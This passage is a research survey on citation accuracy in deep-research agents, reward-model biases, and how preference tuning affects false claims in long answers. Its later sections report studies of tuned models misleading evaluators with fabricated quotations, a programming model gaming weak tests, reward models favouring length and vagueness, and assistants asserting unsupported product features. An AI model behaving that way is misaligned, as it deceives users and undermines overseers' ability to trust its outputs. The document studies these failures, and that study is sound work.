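*DeepResearch Bench*'s own citation scores look much better. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes the benchmark as 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts each statement with its link and judges whether the linked page supports it. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs judged to be supported, and "effective citations" is the average number of supported citations per report. Perplexity Deep Research scored 90.2% for accuracy, with 31 effective citations per report. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had a lower accuracy, 81.4%, but 111 effective citations.

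Other tests give lower figures. Rao and colleagues report that on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark that grades reports in several areas, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the DeepTRACE audit found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

These numbers don't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the tests count different things. Suppose that a report has 100 sentences that need a source. Sixty of them cite one, and the cited pages support 48. Ten of those 48 sentences cite two pages and need both of them, while all the other cited sentences have one page each. The same report then gets three different scores:

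| What the test counts | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sentences that their pages jointly support | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| Pairs of a sentence and a page, each judged separately | 38 of 70 | 54% |
| All sentences that need a source and have adequate support | 48 of 100 | 48% |

Onweller and colleagues use the second method, and Hirsch and colleagues use the third for their final reports. Only the third lowers the score when a report leaves claims uncited. In *DREAM* (2026), the open-source system Tongyi Deep Research scored 55.1 for factuality, second among the three systems compared, but only 1.0 for citations because it rarely connected a claim to a specific source. A test of only the few citations it gave could have produced a much higher score.

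Dead links also affect citation accuracy. Rao and colleagues point out that the measure in *DeepResearch Bench* assumes that every cited page can be opened. If 81.4% of Gemini's working citations supported their claims and 18.5% of its links were already dead at the time, only about two thirds of all its citations would have led to a working page that supported the claim.

The tests also use different judge models and versions of the systems. *DRBench Pro* (2026) similarly warns about comparing results across benchmarks. A percentage is most useful for comparing systems within one test, and even there the ranking can depend on the measure. Perplexity scored higher than Gemini on accuracy, but a reader who wanted as many supported facts as possible might prefer the Gemini report and accept the extra checking.

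### What developers report about newer models

All the results above come from tests of earlier models, the newest of which are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have published their own tests of some later models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. The test measures how often a new answer contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. The rates appear only in a chart, with no numbers in the text. They don't estimate errors in ordinary use, because the conversations were chosen for their difficulty.

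That choice may favor the new model. If some of the flagged mistakes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test includes questions that model got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra could do better on them without being more accurate in general. The description also doesn't separate long answers from short ones or mention citations, so the result can't be compared with the support scores in independent audits.

Answer length also matters, because a single error fails an answer, which favors short ones. OpenAI reports a similar reduction in errors for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models. On HealthBench, a separate test of health questions, their answers were about 45% and 35% shorter, respectively, than those of the models they replaced. If they also wrote less in the flagged conversations, that could account for part of the improvement. This explanation is less likely for GPT-6 Astra, whose HealthBench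 answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In another test, OpenAI gives a model a task that normally requires a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final answer mentions this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Without that disclosure, a reader may assume that an answer from the model's memory is based on current web pages.

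Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an independent test by Onweller and colleagues, cited pages supported 58.7% of Sonnet 4.6's claims. Anthropic's statement is too general to show how much higher Sonnet 5 would score on that test.

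## What do human raters and reward models prefer?

Preference tuning can discourage a false claim or an unsupported citation only if raters notice it and let it affect their choice. The reward model, or the LLM judge used in place of raters, must then learn the same preference. In tests, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in confident answers than in cautious ones, and reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. The evidence on citations is mixed. Visitors to a public website favored answers with more citations even when the cited pages were irrelevant, while trained researchers favored citations that supported the text.

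### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A second group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models of the time. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors much less.

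The raters may not have cared about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. There are signs that they didn't notice them. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals). They also reported more factual errors in a text when it appeared under the wrong prompt, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. A poor overall impression apparently made them more willing to believe the facts were wrong.

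In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers saw only the resulting texts and marked the errors. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in the assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because those texts were shorter and claimed less.

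The researchers who supplied these "expert" labels also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The comparison also leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this doesn't show that raters were rewarding tone, since the assertive texts may have been better in other ways. The models are now old, but the finding about people is probably less dated, because a reader in a hurry still has to judge a text partly by how it sounds.

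### Hedged answers and plain ones

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored answers to questions about capital cities when they were stated plainly, hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") or given with added certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's"). Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

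Human raters' actual choices were much less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues searched the datasets used to train that reward model for the same kinds of phrase. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. They didn't favor added certainty either, which was slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

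The reward model seems to have turned a slight preference into a very strong one, but the two tests aren't fully comparable. The datasets contain whole answers that differ in many ways, so a hedged answer can still win because it is more useful. The reward model's inputs contained little besides the opening phrase.

An experiment with 25 people suggests that added certainty doesn't help because plain statements already sound confident. Participants saw the beginning of an AI system's reply to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with added certainty. When the reply was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

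The OpenAssistant model is now outdated, but newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it alongside four others, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct and incorrect answers and compared the scores with the order that a good reward model should produce:

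$$r(C)\ \ge\ r(C+U)\ \ge\ r(I+U)\ \ge\ r(I)$$

$r$ is the reward, $C$ a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ an added expression of uncertainty. Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is therefore reasonable. But all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which reverses the last step. Their accuracy in choosing correct answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

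These were short answers to reasoning and knowledge questions, so one phrase qualified the entire response. In a long report, a hedge may apply to only one claim out of fifty, and this test doesn't show how much such a hedge would lower the report's score.

Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers, $h$, from which it computes the score. The researchers took the average of these lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$, that tracks hedging. They then removed that part of every answer's representation:

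$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

After this change, each model tended to prefer direct answers on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers on the others. No model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell significantly. The same method also reduced length bias but did little to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Sycophancy apparently doesn't lie along a single direction.

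### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence on length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets and measured how strongly the scores correlated with answer length.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy in predicting the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing long answers to questions | 0.72 | 61.5% |
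| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | Automatically generated pairs | 0.67 | 80% |

In all three datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one slightly more than half the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training pairs to remove this advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. A different change to the training roughly halved the correlation with length without lowering accuracy, so a reward model doesn't have to depend so heavily on length.

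They also used the WebGPT reward model to tune a small language model. The model's answers grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230, and their reward rose. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after tuning, they found that only 2% of the reward gain was unrelated to length.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the untuned one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model tuned on the learned reward. The judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. When the researchers selected the longest of every eight answers from the untuned model, the judges preferred these selections only 48% of the time, even though they were longer than the answers from the model tuned on the formula.

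Developers have since tried to remove this bias toward longer answers, and some newer reward models err in the other direction. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones that averaged either 171 words or, when padded, 477. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the correct solutions were of normal length, but it favored them when they were padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose a correct solution when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong one.

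Removing padding from a mathematical solution leaves it complete, but shortening a research report can remove information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two corrections for length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. A length correction that works for mathematics could therefore make a reward model worse at judging literature reviews.

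Reward models can also favor features that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared their choices with people's on pairs of answers, one of which was altered to add a particular feature. The gap between reward models and people was over 50% for vagueness and for jargon, but only about 15% for structured formatting. LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. A preference for vague answers means a model could get a higher reward by becoming less specific, without getting any more facts right.

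### Can reward models recognize an accurate answer?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 475 prompts, most of them taken from real conversations with a chatbot. For each prompt, the reward model had to give its highest score to the one accurate answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the wrong answers were ordinary model output, and others came from models that the researchers told to make subtle factual errors.

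| Reward model or LLM judge | Accurate answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% |

These are among the best of more than 100 models tested, and they clearly have some ability to recognize errors. If the three comparisons in each prompt were independent, a score of 84.6% would mean choosing the accurate answer in about 95% of pairs. But two language models supplied the labels. The researchers kept an answer only if both agreed on it, and they spot-checked the results. An answer with an error that both language models missed would still count as accurate, and a question on which they disagreed, which may well have been harder, would not appear.

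A reward model with a high score can also be biased against doubt. Fein and colleagues tested the Skywork model in the table, which is the leaderboard leader. It can often identify the accurate answer, but like the other models they tested, it scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged.

Long texts make the task harder. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on answers of at least 200 tokens, many of which ran to thousands. The same Skywork model picked the best of four answers 85.9% of the time on general questions, but only 57.7% when the answers drew on retrieved documents. GPT-4.1 did better on answers that drew on retrieved documents (70.6%) than on general questions (58.0%). A reward model that works well on one kind of long answer may therefore be a poor choice for another.

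GPT-4o chose the best answers for these tasks by scoring them against criteria it had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choices. A reward model's score on these tasks therefore measures agreement with two LLM judges more than it measures accuracy. The chosen answers were also longer, by 55% on average for the tasks with retrieved documents, so a reward model with a bias toward length would have an advantage.

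Huang and colleagues examined errors more directly by planting a single factual or safety error at different points in answers of different lengths. Whether a reward model detected the error depended on its position. Answer length also affected detection by models that write out their judgment, but it mattered less for models that output only a score. If a reward model tends to overlook errors in one part of a report, tuning a language model with it does little to discourage errors there.

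### Votes on answers with citations

Two public platforms have collected votes on pairs of answers with citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers everyday questions to models with web search. More than 11,000 people used it over seven weeks and cast about 12,600 votes. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers questions about the scientific literature. Its main dataset has about 20,800 votes from 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training.

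Both teams added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z\big)$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the two models. $z$ is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, put on a common scale, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the models are equally strong and $\gamma$ is 0.29, a one-unit lead in the feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

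| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Included above |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues found that some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, while others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter would have to read the page to notice either fault. Citations of this kind scored well for topic but badly for support in the audits by Onweller and colleagues.

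The finding comes from about 800 conversations, in which a language model labeled each claim and its citation. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, but the sample is too small to show that voters ignored them.

Voters were also slightly more likely to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a request about current events, so voters may have had good reason to reject answers that cited them.

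The researchers who rated answers for SciArena favored those whose citations supported the text over those whose citations did not. The contrast with Search Arena is inexact, however, because SciArena puts irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, and the raters may have objected mainly to the contradictions.

### More sources, but fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

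$$C_D=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$, and the sum covers every source that the answer cites. The value is 0 if every citation goes to the same source, and it rises as the answer spreads its citations evenly over more sources. For example:

| Answer | Number of citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cites six papers once each | 6 | 2.58 |
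| Cites the same six papers twice each | 12 | 2.58 |
| Cites one paper six times | 6 | 0 |

Answers with diversity one standard deviation higher were 1.8 points more likely to win, while those with one standard deviation more citations were 3.5 points less likely to win. Each estimate controls for the other feature, the answer's length, and how much of its content was missing from the competing answer. At a given level of diversity, extra citations often repeat sources already cited, as in the second row of the table. The researchers' apparent dislike of citations may therefore be largely a dislike of repetition and clutter.

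This also helps explain why the original SciArena analysis found a small positive effect for the number of citations. An answer with more citations usually also cites more sources, so a simple count combines something the researchers liked with something they didn't.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, another set of research questions, which had 169 usable comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level training. The effects there were larger, at +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. Answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list were also less likely to win, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. Longer answers did much better in ResearchQA (+21.4 points), but length had no significant effect in SciArena. The ResearchQA figures are much less certain because there were so few comparisons and only two models wrote all the answers.

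### Why the studies disagree

The voters had different levels of expertise. A researcher may remember what a well-known paper found and notice a misuse of it without opening it, while a member of the public asking for a product recommendation usually can't spot the misuse of a web page that way. SciArena's training may also have made its voters more attentive to sources. The researchers in both datasets that Hou and colleagues used could open the cited works, but they may not have done so before every vote.

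The platforms also produced their citations differently. In SciArena, the two competing models received the same 30 passages from papers, so a longer list of citations didn't mean one had searched more. In Search Arena, each product did its own searching. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it had more search results and 57.6% when it had fewer. Products that searched more also cited more pages, and an answer with more cited claims, relevant or not, may say more. Voters may therefore have liked the fuller answer and not the citations themselves.

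Statistical controls can remove only the influences that researchers measure. Miroyan et al. and Hou et al. describe their results as correlations and don't claim that citations caused the votes. A stronger test would show people two copies of the same answer with only the citations changed. The results are also patterns in preference data, so they don't show what a model trained on those votes would do.

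### Judges that can't open the sources

Developers often use LLM judges in place of expert voters. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate sample, a second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the original vote 82% of the time.

Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four open models that could see the citations but couldn't open the sources. The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points per standard deviation.

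| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four LLM judges reacted to the diversity of references about three or four times as strongly as the researchers did. The judges disagreed much more about the number of citations, so the choice of judge could change which answers are marked as "preferred" in a training set. On ResearchQA, however, people reacted more strongly to diversity than any of the models did, so LLM judges do not always overvalue a varied reference list.

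Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the judges. They left the text of an answer unchanged, damaged its reference list, and asked the judges to choose again. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But the judges penalized random incorrect past years more than impossible future years, which would be odd if they were checking whether the references could be real.

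Swapping the web addresses, so that titles linked to the wrong papers, had much less effect. It lowered the preference by 2 to 4 points, and the change was significant for only two of the four judges. A judge that can't open links has little way of detecting the swap.

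## Does ordinary preference tuning make long answers less accurate?

Ordinary preference tuning rewards general helpfulness and has no separate reward for accuracy. In the experiments that count claims before and after tuning, the tuned models make more correct claims and usually more false ones too. The share of false claims rises on some tasks and falls on others. In one recent model, the share fell sharply, largely because the model declined to answer many more questions.

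### Why audits can't settle the question

Audits of commercial models compare finished products. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on citation support than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models may differ in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and use of search, and an outsider can't tell which of these differences lowered the score.

Open models can pose the same problem. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared the official chat version of Qwen 3 4B with versions they trained themselves. They warn that the comparison isn't controlled, because the official model had different training examples and extra training stages, and may have seen the test questions.

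A fair test compares two checkpoints (saved copies) of the same model, one from just before preference tuning and one from just after. Both must answer the same prompts, and the same evaluator must score their answers. Comparing a base model with its chat version gives weaker evidence, because the chat version has also had supervised fine-tuning.

### FLAME's experiment with Llama-2 70B

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison with Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then answered a larger set of prompts several times each and scored its own answers on how well they followed the instructions. The researchers used pairs of better and worse answers as the DPO training data, without human comparisons or a separate score for accuracy.

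Lin and colleagues tested each version on 183 biographies, 241 factual prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark (a subset called AlpacaFact), and 141 prompts from the FAVA collection. The table gives the FActScore without its length penalty and the average numbers of correct and false claims per answer. The last row shows how often an LLM judge preferred each version's answers to those of the ordinary DPO model on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following.

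| Test and measure | Supervised fine-tuning only | With ordinary DPO | With DPO for accuracy only | FLAME's full recipe | Llama-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 44.7 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 33.2 |
| Biographies, correct claims | 21.1 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| Biographies, false claims | 26.8 | 35.0 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 43.6 |
| AlpacaFact, FActScore | 38.6 | 41.6 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
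| AlpacaFact, correct claims | 16.7 | 22.9 | 17.5 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| AlpacaFact, false claims | 29.0 | 34.6 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| FAVA, FActScore | 54.4 | 52.9 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 47.5 |
| FAVA, correct claims | 21.2 | 28.1 | 20.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 |
| FAVA, false claims | 25.8 | 26.8 | 15.9 | 22.2 | 31.3 |
| Win rate against ordinary DPO | 27.1% | 50.0% | 40.8% | 51.2% | 66.2% |

On biographies, ordinary DPO added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones per answer, a 31% rise in false claims. The score fell by only 2.4 points, which could partly be chance with 183 biographies, but the rise in false claims is harder to attribute to chance. Some of that rise came from the biographies growing 22% longer, but false claims grew faster than the text, so the added material was probably less accurate than what the model wrote before.

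On AlpacaFact, FActScore rose by 3.0 points. Answers grew by 64% and had 5.6 more false claims on average, but they gained even more correct ones. On FAVA, the score fell by 1.5 points, even though answers gained an average of 6.9 correct claims and only 1.0 false one. This can happen because FActScore gives every answer the same weight, however many claims it makes. If all the FAVA claims are pooled instead, the correct share rises from 45% to 51%.

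Supervised fine-tuning, rather than DPO, caused most of the drop in biography scores. The base model scored 53.1 when Lin and colleagues gave it five sample answers to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 8.4 points and DPO lowered it by another 2.4, although the base model's biographies also made far fewer claims.

Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own tuned version, made 43.6 false claims per biography, more than any other version in the table. Lin and colleagues suggest from this that standard commercial tuning may encourage false claims. They may be right, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Meta used its own data for both stages of tuning.

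### FLAME's corrected recipe

The full method changes both training stages. The fine-tuned model first sorts prompts into those that need factual answers, such as a request for a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For factual prompts, supervised fine-tuning uses answers sampled from the base model instead of human-written ones, to avoid training the model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining.

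For the DPO stage, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary preference pairs and added a second set for factual prompts. A fact-checking program with retrieval scored several answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the most accurate answer with the least accurate. They discarded pairs whose instruction-following scores differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale, which limits how much the accuracy pairs can reduce helpfulness.

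The resulting model scored 47.9 on biographies and won 51.2% of its comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. On average, its biographies had 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more correct ones. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known subject, with many errors, while the corrected model wrote a shorter one. Training on only the accuracy pairs reduced errors further but lowered the win rate to 40.8%.

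Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the 70B models and confirmed only part of this result. Their version of the full recipe scored 54.2 on biographies, higher than the original, but won only 37.7% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO. They had to use a different judge and replace the unreleased reward models with open ones, which may explain the lower win rate. Still, the claim that the recipe improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness now has less support.

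How well the recipe works may also depend on the model. When Amatya and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, factual precision on biographies was 33.8%, not significantly different from the original model's 35.1%. Becker and colleagues tried the supervised half of the recipe on Qwen 3 4B, and it did no better than standard fine-tuning.

### OLMo 3 before and after DPO

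The developers of OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, published checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Becker and colleagues tested all three 7B checkpoints on 500 biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia, and on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 people, places and other subjects. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page, so they checked the WildHalu answers against Google Search results.

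| Test | Last training stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | Supervised fine-tuning | 7 | 6,939 | about 1,970 | 77.9% |
| WildHalu | DPO | 25 | 7,566 | about 2,310 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | Verifiable rewards | 29 | 7,235 | about 1,980 | 78.5% |
| Biographies | Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,470 | 30.7% |
| Biographies | DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,210 | 45.7% |
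| Biographies | Verifiable rewards | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,520 | 51.8% |

The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the number of supported claims and their share, and they exclude claims that the checker could neither support nor reject.

DPO had much the same effect on WildHalu as on FLAME's biographies. It increased the number of both supported and unsupported claims, and slightly lowered the share that were supported. On OLMo 3's own biographies, however, the number of unsupported claims fell by 41%.

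Refusals account for almost all of that drop. Before DPO, the model wrote 491 biographies, averaging 21.3 unsupported claims each. Afterwards it wrote only 300, averaging 20.7. Supported claims per biography rose from 9.4 to 17.4, but the model probably refused to write about the more obscure people, which would leave it with easier subjects.

Becker and colleagues also report a FActScore that counts each refusal as fully supported. It almost doubles, from 34.7 to 66.3, which greatly overstates the improvement for someone who needs all 500 biographies. Preference tuning can reduce false claims by teaching a model to decline, but these results don't show which training pairs had that effect.

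### Short questions and supplied texts

Studies of shorter answers also disagree about the effect of tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 short factual questions. Accuracy fell in every pair, for example from 55.3% to 45.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned models also gave more wrong answers with high confidence (an average probability of at least 95% per token). These errors rose from 0.2–0.5% of all questions to 2.5–9.3%.

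Chat formatting explains only part of that increase. When the researchers tested three tuned models without it, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. But the comparison does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because two of the paper's experiments give different counts for the tuned version of Qwen3-8B (1,768 and 924).

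Tests of DPO alone give mixed results. Using an LLM judge, Chaduvula and colleagues found that standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of five models and lowered that of two. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that DPO improved Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA for two sets of fine-tuning data. That benchmark covers common misconceptions, so a higher score doesn't show that the model recalls obscure details more accurately in a long report.

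The best-known evidence in favor of preference tuning is that InstructGPT added unsupported information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text. However, GPT-3 had gone through neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much each stage contributed. The result is also weak evidence about writing from memory, since a model can learn to stick to a supplied text without getting better at recalling facts.

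### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Even if the number of errors stays the same, tuning may make them harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a 7B version of Llama 2. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers tuned it with PPO, using a reward model trained either on ratings of such arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chat models.

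They also tuned a programming model to pass the two simplest tests for each task. This imitated their evaluators, who usually checked a program with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers to the reading questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after tuning.

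| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After tuning, the outputs were correct about as often as before. On the reading questions, evaluators who read arguments from the model tuned on the task-specific reward did worse than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a difference in the questions can't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the tuned model misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

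Both versions of the model invented evidence, but people found the tuned version's evidence more convincing. In one answer about open-access journals, the tuned model defended the wrong option with what looked like quotations, which named researchers and gave figures for the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated, but an evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

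This is only indirect evidence about long factual text, because these arguments are much shorter than a research report and the study didn't count the false claims in them. But if raters miss more errors after one round of tuning, their preferences in the next round may reward those errors.

### Claims about facts the model doesn't have

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a tuned model responds when it lacks a fact. In the paper's Marketplace test, a model acts as a shopping assistant, and the user asks for a product with a certain feature. The assistant has information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. An LLM judge then records what the assistant tells the user.

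After RLHF for user satisfaction, Llama 3 8B more often generated unsupported claims that a product had a feature. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when information about the feature was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the information showed that the product lacked it.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the same facts in multiple-choice form to estimate what it "believed". Their Bullshit Index compares those estimates with what the model told the user:

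$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, $y$ is 1 if it tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. An index near 0 means that the model's claims closely follow its estimates (or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would), and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after tuning. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts reliably, rather than become confused about them.

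The increase in unverified claims was much smaller, about 9.4 percentage points, across 2,400 scenarios for 100 other kinds of assistant. The tuned models came from the same earlier project as the Marketplace scenarios, so the effect may be strongest in Marketplace. The labels are also uncertain because human raters agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, although the LLM judge usually matched the majority.

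Replies to shoppers are very different from factual reports. A report writer may face a similar choice between admitting that a date or figure is missing and supplying a plausible one, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

### More claims, both true and false

FLAME and the OLMo 3 comparison give the most direct evidence on long answers, because they count correct and false claims before and after DPO alone. The table pools the claims from all the answers in each test.

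| Model and test | Correct claims | False or unsupported claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B, biographies | +17% | +31% | 44% → 41% |
| Llama-2 70B, AlpacaFact | +37% | +19% | 37% → 40% |
| Llama-2 70B, FAVA | +33% | +4% | 45% → 51% |
| OLMo 3 7B, WildHalu | +9% | +17% | 78% → 77% |
| OLMo 3 7B, biographies | +13% | −41% | 31% → 46% |

The number of correct claims increased in all five tests, and the number of false claims increased in four. The share of claims that were correct rose in three tests and fell in two. This share falls when the additional claims are less accurate than those the model already made. In the FLAME experiment, about 30% of the net increase in claims was correct on biographies, compared with 53% on AlpacaFact and 87% on FAVA. Longer answers therefore hurt accuracy most on biographies, which require many specific facts about one person.

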